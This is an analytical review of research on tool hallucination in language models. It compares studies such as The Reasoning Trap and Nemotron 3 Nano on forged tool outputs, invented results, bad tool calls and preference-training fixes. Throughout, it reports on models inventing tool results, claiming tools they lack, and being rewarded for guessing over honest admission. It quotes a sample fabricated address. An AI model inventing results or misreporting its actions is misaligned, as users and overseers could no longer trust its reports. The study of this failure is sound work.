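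Forged observations should be rare in that row, so counting them would take many requests. At the hypothetical rates of 0.02% and 0.08%, a test with 50,000 requests would find about 10 forged observations from the masked model and 40 from the unmasked one. Measuring the two parts of the formula separately would be more efficient. The researchers can read the probability of the end-of-turn token after each request without generating anything. To see what the model writes when it doesn't stop, they could forbid the token at that position only and sample the continuation. Ten samples after each of 1,000 requests would give 10,000 continuations to compare.

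Forged tool outputs would be easy to count if the harness recorded every token the model sampled, because any results block among those tokens is forged, however realistic it looks. The researchers should separately count continuations that go straight to an answer. Otherwise, a model that replaced forged outputs with unsupported claims about results would appear to have improved. Some tests should also include tools that fail, since a model can stop correctly after calling a tool and still invent the missing value in its answer.

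Another pair of models could test a compromise, in which the loss includes the tool's output but not the marker that opens it. In a single stream, this would avoid directly training the model to begin a results block, while keeping most of its practice at predicting what its actions do. It might have side effects, though. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* reports malformed calls after the loss was removed from only the tags around a tool call.

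The researchers should repeat all the measurements after reinforcement learning, because in ActObs the benefits of training on tool output appeared mainly at that stage. A reward that depends only on the final answer could also teach either model to invent tool output, whatever it learned during fine-tuning.

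## Whether preference training reaches invented results, and what it costs

*The Reasoning Trap* took a model that reinforcement learning had made much worse at noticing a missing tool and trained it on preference pairs in which the rejected response invented a result. The model hallucinated tools less often but lost about half of the tool-use skill it had gained, and the paper concludes that making a model more reliable unavoidably makes it less capable. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that after a short run of DPO, bad tool calls almost disappeared and accuracy rose.

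### A test with a missing tool

*The Reasoning Trap* introduces SimpleToolHalluBench, a benchmark of requests that a model could fulfil only with a tool it lacks. The researchers took 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark and had GPT-4o write a request for each, such as one for the current time in Park Forest Village. In the no-tool condition, the system prompt lists no tools. In the distractor condition, it describes one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. The right response in both conditions is to admit that the needed tool isn't available.

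The paper describes the no-tool condition as measuring whether a model invents both a function and its output, such as get_current_time and a time of day. The condition would be one of the few direct tests of invented results if it measured only that, but the judge, DeepSeek-R1, is instructed to flag any answer that treats the missing tool as real, calls it, tries to build a replacement, or answers the question directly. A tool call with no invented output therefore counts the same as an invented time.

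The paper's labelled examples include both unsupported result claims and tool calls with no reported result. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address, the model claimed to have used it and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". When a user asked for a $500 transfer between two accounts, a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote a function call and explained that the call would transfer the money. The judge flagged this too, although the model reported no result. In the distractor condition, all three flagged examples are calls to the irrelevant tool or plans to use it, and none contains an invented result.

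The test also ends after one response, so it doesn't show whether a model would report the failure or invent a result after the harness rejected its call.

### How reinforcement learning raised the rate

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReCall, a recipe that uses GRPO to teach a model to reason between tool calls. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *ReCall stands for Reasoning with Tool Call*, describe how they had a language model write a separate set of working Python tools for each synthetic training task. *The Reasoning Trap* used only these tasks, known as SynTool, and left out the search questions in the original mix. It also trained a second model with the same data and reward but without any written reasoning before the calls. The table gives the percentage of flagged responses and the reward on held-out SynTool tasks, and its last two rows show attempts to repair the model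 trained with reasoning:

| Model | No tool | Distractor | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a prompt instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The rise with reasoning is far too large to be noise. The researchers attribute it to the reasoning itself, since the two training runs otherwise match. However, the model without reasoning also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the model with reasoning.

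An earlier version of the paper says that tool hallucination grows in proportion to task performance. If so, the model without reasoning, which improved a quarter as much, should show a quarter of the rise, reaching hallucination rates of about 49% with no tool and 67% with a distractor. Its actual rates were a little lower, at 41.4% and 63.6%. Most of the gap between the two models could therefore come from how much they learned. The researchers could check this by testing a version of the reasoning model whose reward was also about 0.28, since they saved that model every 100 steps.

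Qwen3's thinking mode gives a cleaner comparison because switching it on doesn't change the weights. For the 8B model, it raised the distractor rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is good evidence that reasoning can encourage bad calls. With no tool, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from 12 responses to 16. The 32B model's rates rose by about four points in both conditions.

The researchers also used GRPO to train the model on GSM8K alone, a set of school-level math word problems that involve no tools. The model became more likely to invent tools and to misuse them as its arithmetic improved. This makes it hard to attribute the increase to habits learned from tool transcripts.

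General damage to the model doesn't explain the rise either. After ReCall training, the model was worse at detecting that it had no tools, but its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate test of tool use over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

To look for a cause, the researchers also compared the model's internal activations before and after the mathematics training, using a similarity measure that equals one when two sets of activations have the same structure. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. They conclude that training on reasoning disrupts how the model represents tools.

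That explanation doesn't fit the ReCall model, which hallucinated in at least 90% of cases in both conditions. In a later analysis, its similarity in the early layers fell about equally for tool requests and mathematics problems, to between 0.86 and 0.88. This change was smaller than in the model trained on mathematics.

The paper suggests adjusting a model's activations directly to prevent hallucination. Qi and colleagues point out that the two existing methods of this kind have been tested only on the tool configurations their developers used to tune them.

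### Whether ReCall masked tool output

ReCall probably left tool output out of the loss, but its documentation doesn't confirm this. Its predecessor, *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), masks retrieved text to avoid biasing the model towards it. The project's software page, Agent-RL's *ReCall* (2025), presents the new recipe as a drop-in replacement for the old one and doesn't mention a mask. *The Reasoning Trap* doesn't mention one either when it describes its own version of ReCall.

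The mathematics experiment makes the answer less important. Its training transcripts contained no tool output to mask, and the rates still rose, so masking couldn't have prevented the increase. Predicting tool output couldn't have caused it either, so the result doesn't count against methods such as ActObs and ECHO.

It does support adding tasks the model can't complete. Every SynTool task comes with the tools it needs, and every GSM8K problem has an answer, so neither dataset gives the model a reason to say it can't help.

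The reward in *ReSearch* also favours guessing over an honest report. An answer that shares words with the reference scores between 0 and 1, with 1 for an exact match. An answer with no overlap scores 0.1 if its format is correct. Suppose a search fails and a guess has a one-in-ten chance of being exactly right, with no overlap otherwise. If both are correctly formatted, the guess scores 0.19 on average and an honest admission scores 0.1. ReCall also rewards outcomes, though its formula may differ.

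### What the repairs changed

The prompt instruction told the model not to use any tools that weren't provided, and it barely helped. A test of one sentence is too little to support the paper's conclusion that prompting isn't a viable solution. The instruction doesn't tell the model what to do when a tool is missing, and a model that skips the call and makes up an address has arguably obeyed it. Sethi and colleagues got much better results from a status line that let the model declare failure, although they tested a different model that hadn't been through this training.

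In DPO pairs where the tool was missing, the preferred response acknowledged this and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. In pairs where the tool was available, the preferred response used it and the rejected one refused to answer. This second kind of pair should have kept the model willing to call tools.

DPO removed a little over 60% of the rise in both conditions, but also about half of the gain in reward. If the rates rose in proportion to the reward, stopping reinforcement learning early, at a reward of 0.34, would have given rates of about 64% and 78%. The DPO model's rates were 56% and 71%, seven or eight points lower than this estimate.

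We can't tell how far invented results fell. If 60 of every 90 flagged responses in the no-tool condition were bare calls and 30 contained invented results, DPO could have brought the total down to 56 by removing only bare calls. It probably reduced both, since the rejected responses contained both. *When2Call* gives clearer evidence that preference training can reduce invented answers, because it counts direct answers separately and reports that they fell by half.

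The lost reward is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the model became too cautious, but they don't report how many of the failed SynTool tasks ended in a refusal. If most did, adding pairs that penalise needless refusals might help. If the model instead got worse at planning a series of calls, the DPO training may have been too aggressive or included too few full tasks. This is hard to judge because the paper gives the DPO loss but not the learning rate or the number of pairs.

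### NVIDIA's result

NVIDIA's researchers had their model write 32 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, then turned the solutions into about 50,000 preference pairs. The correct answer was preferred in the first two groups of pairs, one with tools listed in the prompt and one without. In a third group, the prompt listed no tools and any response that tried to call one was rejected.

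They added two terms to the DPO loss to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2 \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.05 \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The KL term penalises drift from the starting model. Training lasted 50 steps with 128 pairs in each, so it could use at most 6,400 pairs. The table gives the results on AIME25, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with no tools available:

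| Benchmark | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Hallucinated calls before | Hallucinated calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 80.88% | 84.58% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA | 65.15% | 69.19% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

On GPQA, the drop in hallucinated calls could explain the whole gain in accuracy. If every response with a hallucinated call was wrong, the other responses were right about 71% of the time. At that rate, replacing 7.6 of every 100 responses with ones free of hallucinated calls would raise accuracy by about 5.4 points, more than the actual gain of 4.0 points. On AIME25, the same calculation accounts for only about one point of the 3.7-point gain. The rest may come from the pairs that rewarded correct answers.

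The released model doesn't use DPO, because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable performance. NVIDIA's researchers don't give hallucination rates for the reinforcement learning stage, but the result is still some evidence against the claim that training on reasoning inherently makes tool hallucination worse. Their reinforcement learning covered mathematics, coding, science questions, office tasks and simulated banking conversations at the same time, whereas *The Reasoning Trap* trained on one dataset at a time. NVIDIA's researchers also found that training on one environment often did lasting damage to performance on other benchmarks.

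### Why the two studies disagree

| | *The Reasoning Trap* | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
|---|---|---|
| Model before DPO | Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning on one dataset | 31.6-billion-parameter model after broad fine-tuning |
| Rates before DPO | 90.2% and 100% | 1.25% and 8.33% |
| Preferred response without a tool | Admit that the tool is missing | Solve the problem by reasoning |
| What counts as hallucination | Calls, invented tools and direct answers | Calls only |
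| Measure of utility | Reward on tasks with tools | Accuracy on tasks without tools |

How each paper measured utility matters most. NVIDIA's researchers tested whether discouraging tool calls hurts a model that doesn't need them, and unsurprisingly it helped. *The Reasoning Trap* tested a model that does need them and found a loss. *Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't report accuracy with tools after DPO, so a similar loss could have gone unnoticed, although the preference pairs with tools were included to prevent one.

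NVIDIA's definition of hallucination also leaves out invented results, such as when a model claims to have run a program but made no call. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a related failure that a count of undeclared calls would miss. When researchers removed the tool for reading a student's financial-aid application, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools, then reported their conclusions as if they came from the missing tool.

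The models' starting points probably also explain some of the difference. NVIDIA's model already avoided undeclared tools in more than 90% of cases, so plenty of good responses could be drawn from its own samples. The ReCall model hallucinated in all 296 distractor cases, so its samples could hardly have included honest responses. Training a model to prefer responses it would almost never write may require larger changes to its weights, which would put its other skills at more risk.

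### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The evidence doesn't support the claim that the trade-off has no known resolution. *The Reasoning Trap* tried one DPO recipe on one model, and Relign, also a DPO method, reduced bad calls while raising the pass rate. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which argues for training models to decline when they are likely to be wrong, repeats the claim.

Some capable reasoning models in the paper also had low hallucination rates. The ordinary version of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, hallucinated in 1.0% of no-tool cases, and its thinking version did so in 4.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated in 34.8% before any training on reasoning. Reasoning raised the rate in every pair of models the researchers compared, but a much stronger model with reasoning still hallucinated far less often than a weak model without it.

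Calling an available tool also doesn't conflict with admitting that one is missing, because the model can see which tools it has and learn a response for each case. Training on both kinds of task, with a reward for the right response to each, would favour a model that does both. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with rewards for admitting that a task was impossible, and it was much more honest than o3 about broken tools. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison shows that one model can improve at both.

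*ToolRLA* (2026) reports a similar result for hallucinated calls, which fell from about 8% after fine-tuning to under 1% after GRPO. The system listed the valid tools at every step, checked each tool name before running a call, and returned an error that the model could correct. About 5% of the fine-tuning transcripts showed the model recovering from such an error. The final rate reflects GRPO and all of these measures together, so GRPO may have contributed little, but it evidently didn't undo the effect of the others.

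Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, found that models can be more accurate while using tools less. They added attempts without tools to each GRPO group and penalised unnecessary calls mainly on easy questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average performance by 7.3% and cut tool calls by 18.3% compared with plain GRPO, and two other models showed similar gains. The benchmarks test mathematics and general knowledge, so the gains may not carry over to questions that need live data.

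Other researchers have changed how models use tools without finding a loss of ability. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives separate credit to different segments of a run, and its models did as well on standard benchmarks without tools after training as before. In *From Proof to Program* (2026), preference training taught models to treat tool output as supporting evidence, which improved both their final answers and their reasoning. Both results are evidence against a general conflict between reliability and capability, though neither paper measured how often models invent results.

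*AgentAbstain* includes a more relevant case, in which the instructions required a verification tool that the agent didn't have. One failure was to invent the result without calling any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 instead listed the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 said the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. This is a single case, but these are strong reasoning models, and they handled the missing tool correctly.

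A trade-off remains when the model can't tell a failure from a success. Suppose a weather service returns 0°C ten times, and five of those readings are defaults sent because a sensor had failed. If nothing else distinguishes them, reporting all ten gives five false temperatures, and rejecting all ten withholds five real ones. Preference training can only change which of these errors the model makes. The model could avoid both only if the service reported that its sensor had failed.
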